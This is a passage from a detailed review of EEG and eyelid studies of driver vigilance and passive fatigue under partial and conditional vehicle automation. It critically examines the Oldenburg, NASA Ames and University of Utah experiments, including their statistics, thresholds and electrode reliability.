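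The two results may be compatible, because Coyne and colleagues measured beta's share of total power and Scanlon and colleagues measured its absolute level. At Fz on the cap, beta rose by 16% over the hour, but theta rose by 29%, so the ratio of beta to theta fell by about 10%. Alpha, measured further back, rose by 36%. In similar data, beta's share of total power would probably fall.

### A gap that did not widen

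The gap between the automated and manual drives did not grow significantly over the hour for alpha in either EEG system, for beta, or for theta on the cap. It should have grown if automation makes people tire faster. PERCLOS was already significantly higher in the automated drive during the first ten minutes. Automation seems to have changed people's state almost at once, and time then affected both drives in much the same way. Passive fatigue that builds up only when the car is driving would not produce this pattern. With only 27 people, though, the study could have missed a modest widening of the gap.

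The exception was theta on the grid's forehead channel. In the manual drive, it rose until the fourth block and then fell. By the last block, it was 2.09 dB (62%) higher in the automated drive than in the manual one. Scanlon and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who are steering may be able to regain vigilance. But the forehead channel is close to the eyes, and they acknowledge that some eye activity may have remained after they cleaned the signal.

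Participants rated their workload lower for the automated drive than for the manual drive, with NASA-TLX scores of 6.98 and 8.16 on a scale from 0 to 20 (p = .012). An hour in the dark made them sleepier in both drives. Their average score on the Stanford Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 to 7, was 2.61 at the start, 4.29 after manual driving and 4.71 after automated driving. The difference between the two drives was not significant.

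On the hazard task, the drivers judged 98.9% of the parked cars correctly in the manual drive and 98.8% in the automated one. In the automated drive they responded a little faster at first and slowed to the manual level by about the third block. This difference in trend was only just significant (p = .047), and the two drives did not differ significantly in any single block. The team had also planned to compare the brain's averaged response to the parked cars, the same kind of measure as the P3a on the test track. The team found no significant difference between the drives or over time, and left the analysis out.

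Alpha therefore rose by 55% with no measurable loss in the ability to spot hazards. The task may have been too easy to reveal a loss, since each car stayed in view for 3.5 seconds. Scanlon and colleagues point to earlier experiments that showed the hazard for only 200 milliseconds, in which detection did get worse with time. Constantly judging the cars may also have kept people more alert than a real Level 2 drive would. The experiment shows that band power changed, but the only evidence that vigilance declined in the automated drive comes from the EEG and the eyelids.

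Lane keeping did get worse in the manual drive. The typical distance from the centre of the lane grew from 0.53 metres in the first block to 0.62 metres in the last. Scanlon and colleagues also found that participants with more beta and theta power on the grid weaved more, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.59 over the whole drive. For theta, the correlation was already 0.60 in the first ten minutes, before an hour of driving had tired anyone, and it did not strengthen later. That suggests a stable difference between people. Some participants may have shown more power simply because they blinked more or tensed their faces as they struggled with the steering. Scanlon and colleagues describe the correlations as support for EEG as a measure of vigilance, but the correlations do not show that a given driver weaves more when their own theta rises, which is the relationship a monitoring system would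 need to rely on.

### Does EEG show the decline first?

Scanlon and colleagues conclude that EEG can reveal a decline in vigilance before behaviour does. Many researchers share this view. The review *Sensing Technologies and Physiological Parameters for Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection* cites early change as a reason to prefer physiological signals in general. The table lists the first block in which each measure in the Oldenburg experiment differed significantly from the opening ten minutes.

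| Measure | Drives included in the test | First significant change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpha, cap | Both, averaged | Block 2 |
| Theta, cap | Both, averaged | Block 2 |
| Beta, cap | Both, averaged | Block 3 |
| Alpha, grid | Both, averaged | Block 3 |
| Beta, grid | Both, averaged | Block 3 |
| Theta, grid | Both, averaged | Block 4 |
| PERCLOS | Each separately | Block 3 in both |
| Lane keeping | Manual only | Block 5 |

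With the cap, alpha and theta changed one block before PERCLOS and three blocks before lane keeping. With the grid, the system meant for use outside the laboratory, no band changed before PERCLOS, and theta changed after it. An eyelid-tracking camera, which the driver does not have to wear, did as well as the grid.

The comparison also favours EEG because averaging two drives per person removes some of the random variation, so the EEG tests could detect smaller changes than the tests for PERCLOS and lane keeping. In the manual drive, PERCLOS rose from 0.019 to 0.026 between the first and second blocks, an increase of more than a third, but the rise was not significant. A change may have begun before the first significant block, which shows only when it became large enough for a particular test to detect. The early rise in alpha recorded by the cap was large compared with its random variation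 and might well have been significant in one drive alone, but the team reports no such test.

Even if alpha did change first, it may not have been an early sign of the decline in driving. It could have risen because people settled into an unfamiliar simulator and relaxed. On the cap, alpha rose by 0.68 dB between the first and second blocks and by 1.05 dB by the third, then almost levelled off, while lane keeping was still getting worse at the end of the hour. Deciding between these explanations would require checking whether the drivers whose alpha rose most in the first 20 minutes were the ones who later drifted.

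In a newer simulator study, the drivers' own reports changed before most of the EEG measures. For *Comparative Prefrontal Multimodal Physiological Signatures Under Active- and Passive-Fatigue-Inducing Simulated Driving Paradigms*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had 11 men drive a monotonous motorway for 80 minutes, using cruise control whenever possible. The men rated their fatigue every ten minutes, and the team used facial video to time the changes between ratings more precisely. On average, the drivers passed from no fatigue to moderate fatigue after about 25 minutes and to severe fatigue after about 40. Averaged over three forehead electrodes, the shares of alpha and beta power changed significantly only at the step from moderate to severe, when alpha rose from 44.6% to 45.8% and beta fell from 39.8% to 38.7%. One electrode, on the left, showed a rise in alpha at the earlier step.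 The sample was small and forehead electrodes are badly placed for recording parietal alpha, so this is weak evidence against an early EEG signal, but it does show that the order in which reports and EEG change depends on the electrodes and the measure.

Averages over ten-minute blocks also hide differences between people. In *Beyond the time-on-task*, Giorgi, Ronca and colleagues (2025) criticise the common practice of labelling the start of a long drive "alert" and the end "fatigued" for everyone. In their study, 14 professional drivers drove an easy route manually for 45 minutes, once in a simulator and once on real roads without other traffic. For each driver, they identified the minutes with the lowest and highest parietal alpha, relative to that person's alpha at rest with eyes closed. The lowest values tended to come early and the highest late, but the timing varied widely. A smooth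 rise in a group average could therefore come from individual drivers whose alpha jumps at quite different times, which matters because a car has to respond to its own driver.

Giorgi and colleagues propose using each driver's alpha to define when that driver was fatigued. This solves the timing problem only if high alpha means fatigue. In their study, heart rate was higher in high-alpha minutes than in low-alpha ones, whereas Coyne and colleagues found that heart rate fell with fatigue. The alpha peaks may therefore partly reflect something other than fatigue.

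### What a lost forehead channel means in practice

People will not wear a 24-electrode gel cap to drive to work, so a smaller system would have to replace it. *Concealed, Unobtrusive Ear-Centered EEG Acquisition* (Bleichner and Debener, 2017) describes the grid from which the trEEGrid descends, a flexible adhesive strip worn around the ear, with ten printed electrodes and a drop of gel on each. In *The Sensitivity of Ear-EEG*, a modelling study, a grid in this position lost 67% of the signal on average compared with a full cap, and up to 97% for distant areas at the front and back of the head. The trEEGrid used in the driving experiment adds electrodes on the face and forehead, so these figures do not apply to it directly, but they explain why it needs the forehead channel to measure frontal theta.

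That channel failed in six of the 27 participants because of noise or a lost connection, which left grid measurements of theta and beta for only 21 participants, but of alpha for all 27. Scanlon and colleagues estimated the signals of failed cap electrodes from the electrodes around them, but the grid has too few electrodes, too far apart, for this to work.

Six failures in 27 is 22%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 41%. The failures occurred under good conditions, with researchers preparing the skin, checking the contacts and seating the participants in a still room. In a car, a driver might put on the patch in a hurry, sweat, or rub their forehead. A monitor that relied on frontal theta, or on the theta-alpha ratio, would have had no usable reading for more than one driver in five. It would also have to detect the failure, because noise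 from a loose electrode adds power to the recording and could otherwise look like the rise that Scanlon and colleagues associate with fatigue.

Better electrodes may reduce the problem. Da Silva Souto, Pätzold and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-gelled Electrode Grid for Self-Applied EEG Sleep Monitoring at Home*, found that in 11 of 15 cases a pre-gelled electrode with no connection at the start regained it during the night, though this is less useful for a 40-minute commute than for a sleep study. Electrodes inside the ear canal are another option. A recent review, *Recent Progress in In-Ear EEG Technology and Its Emerging Real-World Applications*, cites a simulated-driving study in which in-ear electrodes distinguished alert from drowsy states with 88.3% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for scalp electrodes.

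The trEEGrid remains a research tool. In August 2026 its developers presented a self-applied version that can record for up to 24 hours, and they list driver monitoring among its uses (Fraunhofer IDMT, *MoBi 2026*, 2026). According to the institute's page on the driving project, *Intelligent analysis of drivers' attention in autonomous vehicles*, the sensor and software demonstrators are for research and development only.

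### Forty minutes to passive fatigue?

Scanlon and colleagues had the same people drive in both modes, whereas Zhang and colleagues used different people in each. They divided 48 drivers, aged 20 to 35, into four groups of 12. Two groups drove manually and two rode in an automated car. In each mode, one group had a straight, empty motorway and the other a varied route through cities, towns and tunnels. Each drive took place in the morning and lasted an hour, but the driver pulled over every ten minutes to fill in the NASA-TLX, which must have interrupted the monotony.

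The researchers do not give the simulated car an SAE level. The car steered and controlled its own speed, and it never issued a takeover request. Drivers in both modes had to brake when a picture appeared at the side of the road, about once a minute, and a response slower than two seconds counted as an error. The automated groups therefore had to monitor the road, which is closer to Level 2 than to the eyes-off driving that Level 3 allows.

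Zhang and colleagues measured absolute alpha power at three parietal electrodes. They found no significant difference between manual and automated driving in any block on the varied route. On the monotonous road, alpha was significantly higher in the automated group in the fourth block (30 to 40 minutes) and the sixth (50 to 60 minutes), but not in the fifth. They conclude that passive fatigue sets in after about 40 minutes, and suggest that drivers noticed their fatigue in the fifth block and temporarily overcame it.

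Responses to the pictures followed the same uneven course. In the fourth block, automated drivers took 1.77 seconds on average to brake and were 81% accurate, while manual drivers took 1.41 seconds and were 93% accurate. In the sixth, automated drivers took 1.74 seconds and were 84% accurate, while manual drivers took 1.38 seconds and were 95% accurate. Response times were the same in both modes during the first block, which counts against the explanation that automated drivers were slower because their feet were further from the pedals. These results are better evidence of declining vigilance than any from the Oldenburg hazard task, where drivers had a car to judge every five seconds and less chance to let their attention wander.

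The alpha result is much less secure because the printed statistics contradict one another. The same result, F(1, 37) = 4.651 with p = .038, appears for the overall interaction between driving mode, route and time and for each of the six blocks on the monotonous road, yet the paper reports a significant effect in only two of those blocks. The effect sizes do differ, so they allow a partial check. Zhang and colleagues use partial eta squared (η²), for which F = 37 × η² / (1 − η²), and F must exceed about 4.1 to be significant here.

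| Block | Printed effect size | F implied by the effect size | Reported as significant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.026 | 0.99 | No |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.19 | No |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.68 | No |
| 4 | 0.062 | 2.45 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.040 | 1.54 | No |
| 6 | 0.015 | 0.56 | Yes |

If the effect sizes are correct, alpha did not differ significantly in any block, and the difference was larger in the fifth block than in the sixth. The effect sizes could also be misprints. The pattern that Zhang and colleagues attribute to drivers recovering and relapsing may not exist, and checking this would require reanalysing the data.

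The statistics for the detection task have a similar fault. Zhang and colleagues report identical results for response time and accuracy in the tests of driving mode, route, and the interaction between mode and time. Two different measures would almost never agree to three decimal places, so at least one set was probably copied by mistake. The tests for individual blocks do differ between the two measures, and the averages quoted above belong to those tests.

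### What the alpha threshold separates

Zhang and colleagues then looked for a level of alpha that would identify passive fatigue. They used a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a standard way to judge how well a single measure separates two groups. Drivers whose alpha is above a chosen threshold are classed as fatigued. Sensitivity is the proportion of the fatigued group above the threshold, and specificity is the proportion of the awake group below it. Lowering the threshold catches more of the fatigued drivers but also flags more of the awake ones. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) for every possible threshold.

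The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen value from the fatigued group exceeds a randomly chosen value from the awake group, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Zhang and colleagues obtained 0.78. They then chose the threshold that maximised sensitivity + specificity − 1, an alpha power of 0.000852, which gave a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% (0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6).

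The researchers labelled the data by driving condition, which limits what these figures show. The "awake" data came from the manual drivers on the monotonous road in blocks four and six, and the "passive fatigue" data came from the automated drivers on the same road in the same blocks. The researchers did not use questionnaires, missed pictures or eyelid measures to assign the labels. The analysis therefore shows that alpha can distinguish, moderately well, people in an automated car from a different group who were driving manually.

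The drivers' own reports did not support the labels either. Over the hour, sleepiness rose from 1.7 to 4.0 on a scale from 0 to 10, and lack of energy rose from 1.4 to 3.4, but driving mode had no significant effect on either. The "awake" group had also spent an hour on an empty road and may have been just as tired.

In the Oldenburg study, alpha was higher during automated driving than during manual driving throughout the hour, and the gap did not grow significantly. If Scanlon and colleagues derived a threshold in the same way as Zhang and colleagues, it would tend to label people as fatigued soon after they switched on the automation. It would only indicate whether the automation was on, which the car's own system already registers. A useful threshold has to separate alert people from fatigued people when all of them are in automated cars, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether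 theirs does.

The threshold of 0.000852 would not transfer to another laboratory. Absolute power is hard to compare between people or calculation methods, and the threshold comes from two groups of at most 12 people each. The researchers chose it and measured its accuracy on the same data, which usually makes a threshold look more accurate than it is. They also describe the alpha values in their study as mostly between 0.0013 and 0.0025. That whole range is above the threshold, so by their criterion nearly every driver would have been fatigued nearly all the time.

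Even a valid threshold with the same accuracy would give many false warnings in everyday use. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 drivers are fatigued. With 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the threshold would correctly flag 90 of them but also flag 270 of the 900 alert drivers, so three out of four warnings would be false.

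## Three NASA simulator experiments: sleepier drivers, no consistent change in band power

A monitor based on band power can also miss sleepy drivers. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* (Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues, 2021) reports three simulator experiments at NASA's Ames Research Center. Participants showed far more signs of falling asleep when they supervised a self-driving car than when they drove, yet EEG power did not differ consistently in any band. Scanlon and colleagues found nearly the reverse in the Oldenburg study, where band power was clearly higher with automation but there was little sign of reduced vigilance except in the eyelids.

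### A country road after six hours' sleep

The three experiments involved 59 people: 19 in the original study, 20 in a replication and 20 in a version with music. The researchers wanted to test ordinary drivers in their usual condition, so they told participants to keep to their normal sleep habits. For two weeks beforehand, each person wore a wrist monitor that estimates sleep from movement. All three groups averaged about six hours a night, so many participants arrived short of sleep.

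Each person then completed two drives of about 48 minutes in a single daytime session, one manual and one automated, in random order. The simulator was a television screen with a steering wheel and pedals, in a dim, quiet room. It showed a flat country road with light traffic. A pedestrian crossed the road three times, and a car in front braked three times. In the automated drive, the car handled these events itself, and the participant never had to take over.

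In both drives, participants had to keep both hands on the wheel and watch the road, and a researcher in the room intervened if they let go. They also pressed a button when they saw a road sign on the right. The route had 63 signs, about one every 45 seconds, so this task left far more idle time than the parked cars did in Oldenburg. In the music version, a playlist the participant had chosen played throughout both drives.

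The paper describes both Level 2 and Level 3 automation as requiring constant supervision, which is wrong for Level 3. Its results apply directly only to partial automation (Level 2).

### The evidence of sleepiness

The main measure was the slow, side-to-side rolling of the eyes that begins as a person drifts towards sleep. Electrodes next to the eyes record this as a slow wave that rises in one channel while it falls in the other. Flynn-Evans counted every such wave that lasted at least half a second, without knowing which drive a recording came from. After each drive, participants rated themselves on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale and took a five-minute reaction-time test on a handheld device. A response slower than 500 milliseconds counted as a lapse.

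| Measure (automated vs manual drive) | Original study | Replication | With music |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow rolling eye movements per drive | 14.47 vs 5.00 | 6.89 vs 0.84 | 5.78 vs 0.78 |
| Karolinska Sleepiness Scale | 6.88 vs 5.35 | 6.63 vs 5.45 | 5.89 vs 4.74 |
| Lapses in the reaction-time test | 2.33 vs 1.00 | 1.68 vs 0.63 | 0.53 vs 0.79 (not significant) |
| Mean reaction time, milliseconds | 318 vs 302 (not significant) | 294 vs 273 | 265 vs 263 (not significant) |

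Slow eye movements were about three times as frequent in the automated drive in the original study, and seven or eight times as frequent in the other two. This is strong evidence because the result appeared in three separate groups and does not depend on participants' own judgement of their state. Sleepiness ratings also rose, by between 1.15 and 1.53 points, compared with the 0.83 points that Figalová and colleagues found between manual driving and Level 3 on the test track. However, each of the three increases was only just significant (p between .04 and .049).

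The reaction-time results are weaker. The original study lost eight people's data to an administrative error, leaving nine. Participants also took the test after the drive, as a new task, so it measures their state at the end of the drive and provides little evidence of how they would have reacted to a hazard on the road.

With music, the difference in lapses disappeared, but the music may not be the reason. The music version had different participants, none of whom habitually slept less than five hours, whereas a few in the other two groups slept very little. Playing music to half of the participants in a single experiment would have been a better test. Music did not keep people awake, since they still had seven times as many slow eye movements in the automated drive.

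Flynn-Evans and colleagues argue that supervision "unmasks" existing sleepiness that steering had kept in check. If so, people who sleep less should be affected more. NASA's news article about the study presents this as a general finding, but it was clear only in the replication, where each extra hour of habitual sleep was associated with about 38% fewer slow eye movements in the automated drive (95% confidence interval 9% to 58%). The original study had a similar trend that was not significant, and the music version had none.

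### No consistent difference in power

The team recorded EEG from four electrodes along the midline of the head (Fz, Cz, Pz and Oz, from front to back). They averaged the four power spectra and used paired t-tests to check, at each frequency, whether the average within-person change between the two drives differed from zero. They report that no frequency showed a consistent rise or fall. The paper plots the average spectrum for each drive and its spread across participants, but gives no effect sizes or confidence intervals for the within-person change, so readers can't tell how large a difference would still be compatible with the data.

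An experiment with 20 people could miss a fairly large change in band power. With that sample size, a paired t-test has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the average change is at least about two thirds of the standard deviation of the individual changes. The researchers based their sample size on reaction time, not EEG. Analysing all 55 usable recordings together would have lowered the detectable change to about 0.4 standard deviations, but they report only separate tests for each study.

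Averaging over the four electrodes makes some changes harder to see. In Oldenburg, automation raised theta by 14% at Fz. If all four electrodes started with equal theta power and theta rose by 14% at Fz alone, the average would rise by only 3.5%.

Averaging over the whole drive also obscures brief changes in band power. In *Increased cerebral activity during microsleeps reflects an unconscious drive to re-establish consciousness*, Zaky, Shoorangiz and colleagues (2023) studied microsleeps, lapses of up to 15 seconds in which a person stops responding and the eyes partly or fully close. Their participants lay in a brain scanner and followed a moving target with a joystick for 50 minutes. The microsleeps lasted 3.5 seconds on average. In those lasting at least four seconds, alpha power was 41% higher in the first two seconds than in the two seconds before onset, and theta power was 7% higher.

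Slow eye movements are not the same as microsleeps, but these figures give an idea of the scale. Suppose that each slow eye movement in the original NASA study marked an episode of 3.5 seconds with 41% more alpha. In the automated drive, the episodes would take up

14.47 × 3.5 s ≈ 51 s,

or 1.8% of 48 minutes. They would raise alpha for the whole drive by 0.018 × 41%, which is about 0.7%. The five episodes in the manual drive would raise it by about 0.25%. The remaining difference of about 0.5%, or 0.02 dB, is far too small for an experiment of this kind to detect. A driver could therefore nod off 14 times in a drive and leave almost no trace in its average alpha power.

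Data cleaning may have removed even that trace. To keep eye movements out of the EEG, the team cut two seconds around every large fluctuation in the eye channels, which removed 16.5% of the recording on average. Slow rolling eye movements also cause fluctuations in those channels, so the cleaning probably removed some of the seconds when people were closest to sleep from the power analysis, although the paper does not report how many.

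However, brief episodes cannot explain all of the disagreement with Oldenburg, where alpha was 55% higher throughout the automated drive. A lasting shift of that size should survive averaging over time and would probably have shown up in at least one of the three NASA studies. Averaging could more easily hide a change that came late in the drive. Zhang and colleagues put the onset of passive fatigue at about 40 minutes, which would leave only the last eight minutes of a NASA drive for it to appear.

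Another possibility is that drowsiness moves alpha in different directions in different people. According to *Automatically Detected Microsleep Episodes in the Fitness-to-Drive Assessment*, alpha falls in drowsy people when their eyes are open and rises when their eyes are closed. If some people in a group stared blankly at the road while others let their eyelids drop, the group's average alpha could stay the same. The direction also varies between studies. In *Psychophysiology of Monotonous Driving, Fatigue and Sleepiness in Train and Non-Professional Drivers*, people who reported more fatigue and sleepiness mostly had less alpha and beta power.

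The researchers did not expect power in delta, the slowest band (1 to 3 Hz here), to differ between the two drives, because delta power builds up with time awake and each participant took both drives on the same day.

The null result is therefore weak evidence that supervision leaves band power unchanged. It is much better evidence that a driver's average band power can look normal when the driver is not alert, since these drivers were plainly sleepier in one of the drives but their band power looked much the same in both.

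### Synchronisation as an alternative to power

Flynn-Evans and colleagues also analysed synchronisation, the extent to which power at different electrodes rises and falls together. They adapted a method from Weistuch, Mujica-Parodi and colleagues (2020), in *Metabolism modulates network synchrony in the aging brain*, who had designed it for brain scans divided into 498 regions. For the four EEG electrodes, it works as follows:

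1. Filter the signal from each electrode so that only one band remains, such as alpha.
2. Use a Hilbert transform, which tracks the size of a wave from moment to moment, to follow how power in that band goes up and down.
3. Calculate the slope of this power curve at each moment.
4. Replace the slope with +1 if power is rising and −1 if it is falling.
5. Add up the values from the four electrodes and average the result over time.

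If power is rising at three electrodes and falling at one, the average across electrodes at that moment is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5. The average is 1 if power is rising at all four, and 0 if it is rising at two and falling at two.

The paper must have left something out of its description of the fifth step. The value is +1 when power is rising at all four electrodes and −1 when it is falling at all four, although the electrodes are moving together equally in both cases. Over a long drive, power at each electrode rises about as often as it falls, so a plain average over time would be close to zero whether or not the electrodes moved together. To measure synchronisation, the analyst has to drop the minus sign (or square the value) at each moment before averaging. The team presumably did this, but the code is available only on request.

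Power and synchronisation can change independently. If the signal at every electrode doubled in amplitude, power would quadruple, but the signals would still rise and fall at the same moments, so synchronisation would stay the same. The signals could also become less synchronised while the average power at each electrode remained constant.

The NASA team found lower delta synchronisation in the automated drive in all three studies (p < .001, p = .003 and p = .002). Alpha synchronisation was lower in the two studies without music (p < .001 and p = .025), and theta synchronisation was lower only in the original study. Chance is unlikely to explain the same delta result in all three studies, although testing five bands in each will produce an occasional false positive.

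The changes were very small, though. Delta synchronisation fell by between 0.0026 and 0.0049, which is less than half a percentage point if the scale runs from 0 to 1. The fall was consistent enough across people to be statistically significant when averaged over most of a 48-minute drive. But a car would have to detect it in one driver within a minute or two, and the study did not test whether that is possible.

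It is also unclear whether the fall in delta synchronisation is related to sleepiness. Flynn-Evans and colleagues suggest that slow, widespread rhythms help to coordinate the decisions and movements of driving. If so, delta synchronisation would fall in anyone who stopped steering, even if they were wide awake. The music version fits this explanation quite well, since delta synchronisation fell there too, while reaction times and lapses did not differ. The paper does not report whether the people with the most slow eye movements also had the largest fall in synchronisation, which would have helped to show whether sleepiness was involved.

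Body movement could also explain why the electrodes looked synchronised in the manual drive. Steering can shake the head and the electrode cables, which adds slow voltages at all four electrodes at once. The cleaning procedure screened only for eye movements. But shaking should also have raised delta power in the manual drive, and the team found no consistent increase.

### Later evidence on synchronisation

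No later study appears to have repeated the NASA analysis in an automated car. *Neural signatures of engagement in driving* (Li, Kambara and Koike, 2025) comes closest. Eleven people drove a racing simulator and then watched a replay of their own drive with their hands on their knees, as if supervising an automated car. The picture was identical both times, so differences in what people saw cannot explain the results. Li and colleagues describe weaker coupling between frontal and motor areas during the replay, in line with the NASA finding, but they used different measures and report no significance test for this comparison. The replay always came second, so fatigue or boredom could have contributed.

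Li and colleagues found higher frontal theta in manual driving than in the replay, as on the test track. Alpha over the visual areas at the back of the head was also higher in manual driving, which is the opposite of what Scanlon and colleagues found. Li and colleagues treat the alpha result as exploratory.

Studies of fatigue in simulated driving have had mixed results. *Directed Brain Network Analysis for Fatigue Driving Based on EEG Source Signals* (Qin, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports that as driving time increased, information passed less efficiently across the brain as a whole in most bands, which is broadly compatible with lower synchronisation. *KenCoh* (2024), which introduces a new statistical method, reports that connectivity differed between alert and drowsy driving mainly in the delta band. But *Reliability of EEG Measures in Driving Fatigue* (Harvy, Bezerianos and Li, 2022)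 cites earlier work in which fatigue increased synchronisation in delta and alpha, the opposite of the NASA result. Those studies measured whether the waves themselves kept in step, while the NASA method tracks how their power rises and falls, so the results need not agree.

Harvy and colleagues also tested whether such measures are repeatable. Thirty students drove manually in a simulator for 90 minutes, then again about a week later. For the 26 with enough usable data, the researchers calculated how much each measure changed between the first 15 minutes and a late stage of the drive, and compared the two sessions. At the scalp electrodes, the change in theta power was the most repeatable, followed by the change in alpha power. Alpha synchronisation was about as repeatable as alpha power, but theta and beta synchronisation were the least repeatable of all the measures. The researchers did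 not test delta, the only band in which the NASA result held in all three studies.

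## Partial automation on real motorways: two studies in Utah

Unlike the Oldenburg and NASA teams, researchers at the University of Utah recorded EEG on public motorways, in production cars and ordinary traffic. In both studies, drivers had to supervise a partially automated (Level 2) car, so the results do not show what happens when a Level 3 driver stops watching the road.

The first study detected no effect of automation on frontal theta or parietal alpha. The second detected none either, even after drivers had used the technology for six to eight weeks. How much these null results mean depends on whether the measures could have detected a real change.

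### 71 drivers, four cars and two roads

*This is your brain on autopilot* (McDonnell, Simmons and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of 71 people in a Cadillac CT6, a Nissan Rogue, a Tesla Model 3 and a Volvo XC90. *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) describes the same experiment in more detail for its sponsor, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. The drivers were 21 to 64 years old, and most had never used partial automation. Some drove only one of the cars, and 24 drove all four on separate days. There were 192 sessions in total.

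Each session had four drives of about 20 minutes, one manual and one at Level 2 on each of two interstates near Salt Lake City. I-15 is straight and carries about 175,000 vehicles a day, while I-80 winds through mountains and carries about 19,000. Participants drove out in one mode and back in the other, and the order varied between people. A researcher sat in the passenger seat, and participants could not use phones or play music.

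After the first two minutes of each drive, participants also did a detection response task. A small motor on the upper arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver responded by pressing a finger switch against the steering wheel.

The team recorded from only three scalp electrodes, too few for independent component analysis to work well, so they used electrodes above and below one eye to estimate how much of each blink or eye movement reached the scalp electrodes and subtracted that amount. They then calculated absolute theta power at Fz and absolute alpha power at Pz.

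Theta did not differ significantly between manual and Level 2 driving (χ² = 0.20, p = .651). McDonnell and colleagues report no change in alpha either, but in the sponsor's report, based on the same drivers, alpha was 5% lower at Level 2 than in manual driving (means of 2.24 and 2.35), a difference that was only just significant (p = .049). The two publications used different statistical models, which may explain the discrepancy. If the difference is real, it suggests that drivers paid slightly more attention to the road under automation.

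### What a Bayes factor adds

As on the test track, a non-significant result does not show that automation had no effect. A p-value of .651 could reflect good evidence of no difference or simply too little evidence. A Bayes factor helps to tell these apart by comparing how probable the data are with and without an effect:

BF = P(data | automation has an effect) / P(data | automation has no effect).

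A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none, and a factor of 0.1 means the reverse. By a common convention, values between 1 and 0.33 are "anecdotal" evidence for no effect, those between 0.33 and 0.1 are moderate evidence, and those between 0.1 and 0.03 are strong evidence. McDonnell and colleagues found that the Bayes factors for both theta and alpha favoured no difference.

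The calculation requires an assumption about how large an effect might be. The top line of the formula is an average over all the sizes the researcher considers possible. If these include many large effects that the data rule out, the average is low and the Bayes factor favours no effect, even when a small effect exists.

A standard approximation shows roughly how this works. When the two models differ by a single parameter,

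BF ≈ e^(χ²/2) / √n,

where n is the number of observations. The alpha analysis in the sponsor's report used 678 recordings. If the theta analysis used about as many, then

BF ≈ e^0.10 / √678 = 1.11 / 26.0 ≈ 0.04,

so the data would be about 24 times as probable if automation had no effect on theta. For alpha, the sponsor's report gives χ² = 3.87, and the same calculation yields 6.9 / 26.0 ≈ 0.27. The data would then be nearly four times as probable with no effect, although the p-value is below .05.

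However, recordings from the same driver are not fully independent. If n were the number of drivers, 71, the Bayes factors would be 0.13 for theta and 0.82 for alpha. These are rough estimates, not the published values, but they suggest moderate to strong evidence against an effect on theta and very little evidence either way about a small fall in alpha.

In *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands Between Manual and Partially Automated Driving*, Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2021) studied the same 71 drivers and found no significant effect of Level 2 on heart rate, heart rate variability or response time, with Bayes factors between 0.0002 and 0.0004. They call this "extreme evidence" for no difference, which is too strong because they compared a model without automation with one in which its effect could also vary by age group, by car and by combination of the two. The second model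 has eight more parameters, and a Bayes factor penalises each unneeded parameter. For the average effect on response time alone, the approximation gives a Bayes factor between 0.2 and 0.5, depending on how one counts the observations.

### Before and after weeks of daily use

Drivers new to automation may watch it closely because they don't yet trust it. *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 30 people who had never used a Level 2 system and commuted at least 40 minutes a day on a highway. Each person did the same four drives as in the first study, took the car home and used it for six to eight weeks, then repeated the drives. *This is your brain on autopilot 2.0* (McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues, 2024) is the journal article reporting the results.

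The table gives the p-values for the EEG. The study's main purpose was to test whether practice changed the effect of automation, and the last row gives the result of that test.

| Comparison | Theta at Fz | Alpha at Pz |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level 2 vs manual | .99 | .63 |
| After practice vs before | .55 | .58 |
| I-80 vs I-15 | .79 | .049 |
| Did practice change the effect of Level 2? | .80 | .83 |

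Only the road made a significant difference to alpha power, which was about 0.10 µV²/Hz lower on the winding I-80 than on I-15, or about 6% of the 1.74 average. The first study also found lower alpha on I-80 (2.26 compared with 2.33, p = .023). Drivers probably paid more visual attention to the bends in both driving modes.

### Slower responses under automation

In the detection response task, by contrast, automation made a clear difference. The table shows average response times in milliseconds.

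| | I-15, before practice | I-15, after practice | I-80, before practice | I-80, after practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | 431 | 419 | 435 | 434 |
| Level 2 | 476 | 439 | 483 | 479 |
| Difference | 45 | 20 | 48 | 45 |

Drivers also missed slightly more vibrations at Level 2. Strayer and colleagues conclude that supervising the car took more mental capacity than driving it, and that practice reduced this extra load on the easier road.

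The slowing is convincing, but the effect of practice is less so. The analysis of response times treated nearly 60,000 button presses as separate observations. It allowed for some people being slower than others overall, but not for automation or practice affecting some people more than others, so it probably overstates how certain the results are. The finding that practice helped on one road but not the other (p = .02) could easily be due to a few of the 30 drivers. The result for missed vibrations is less affected by this problem because it uses one value per drive. On that measure, the effect of automation was highly significant (p < .001), but the effect of practice was not significant.

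Strayer and colleagues describe the task as a more sensitive measure than EEG. However, the EEG models had only one value per drive, so some of the response times' apparent advantage comes from their much larger number of data points.

Slower responses do not necessarily mean a higher workload. In the sponsor's report on the first study, Strayer and colleagues predicted slower responses and more misses in both over-aroused and under-aroused drivers. The EEG was supposed to distinguish the two states, because alpha power should fall when drivers concentrate harder and rise when they disengage, but in the follow-up study alpha neither fell nor rose.

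The first study, *Reliable but multi-dimensional cognitive demand in operating partially automated vehicles* (Lohani, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), gives a hint in the other direction. It compared the same drivers across their visits. At Level 2, a driver tended to respond more slowly on visits when their alpha was higher (r = 0.19). If slow responses came mainly from concentrating on the road, alpha should have been lower on those visits. The correlation is weak, accounting for less than 4% of the variation, but it is a reason not to read every slow response as a sign of effort.

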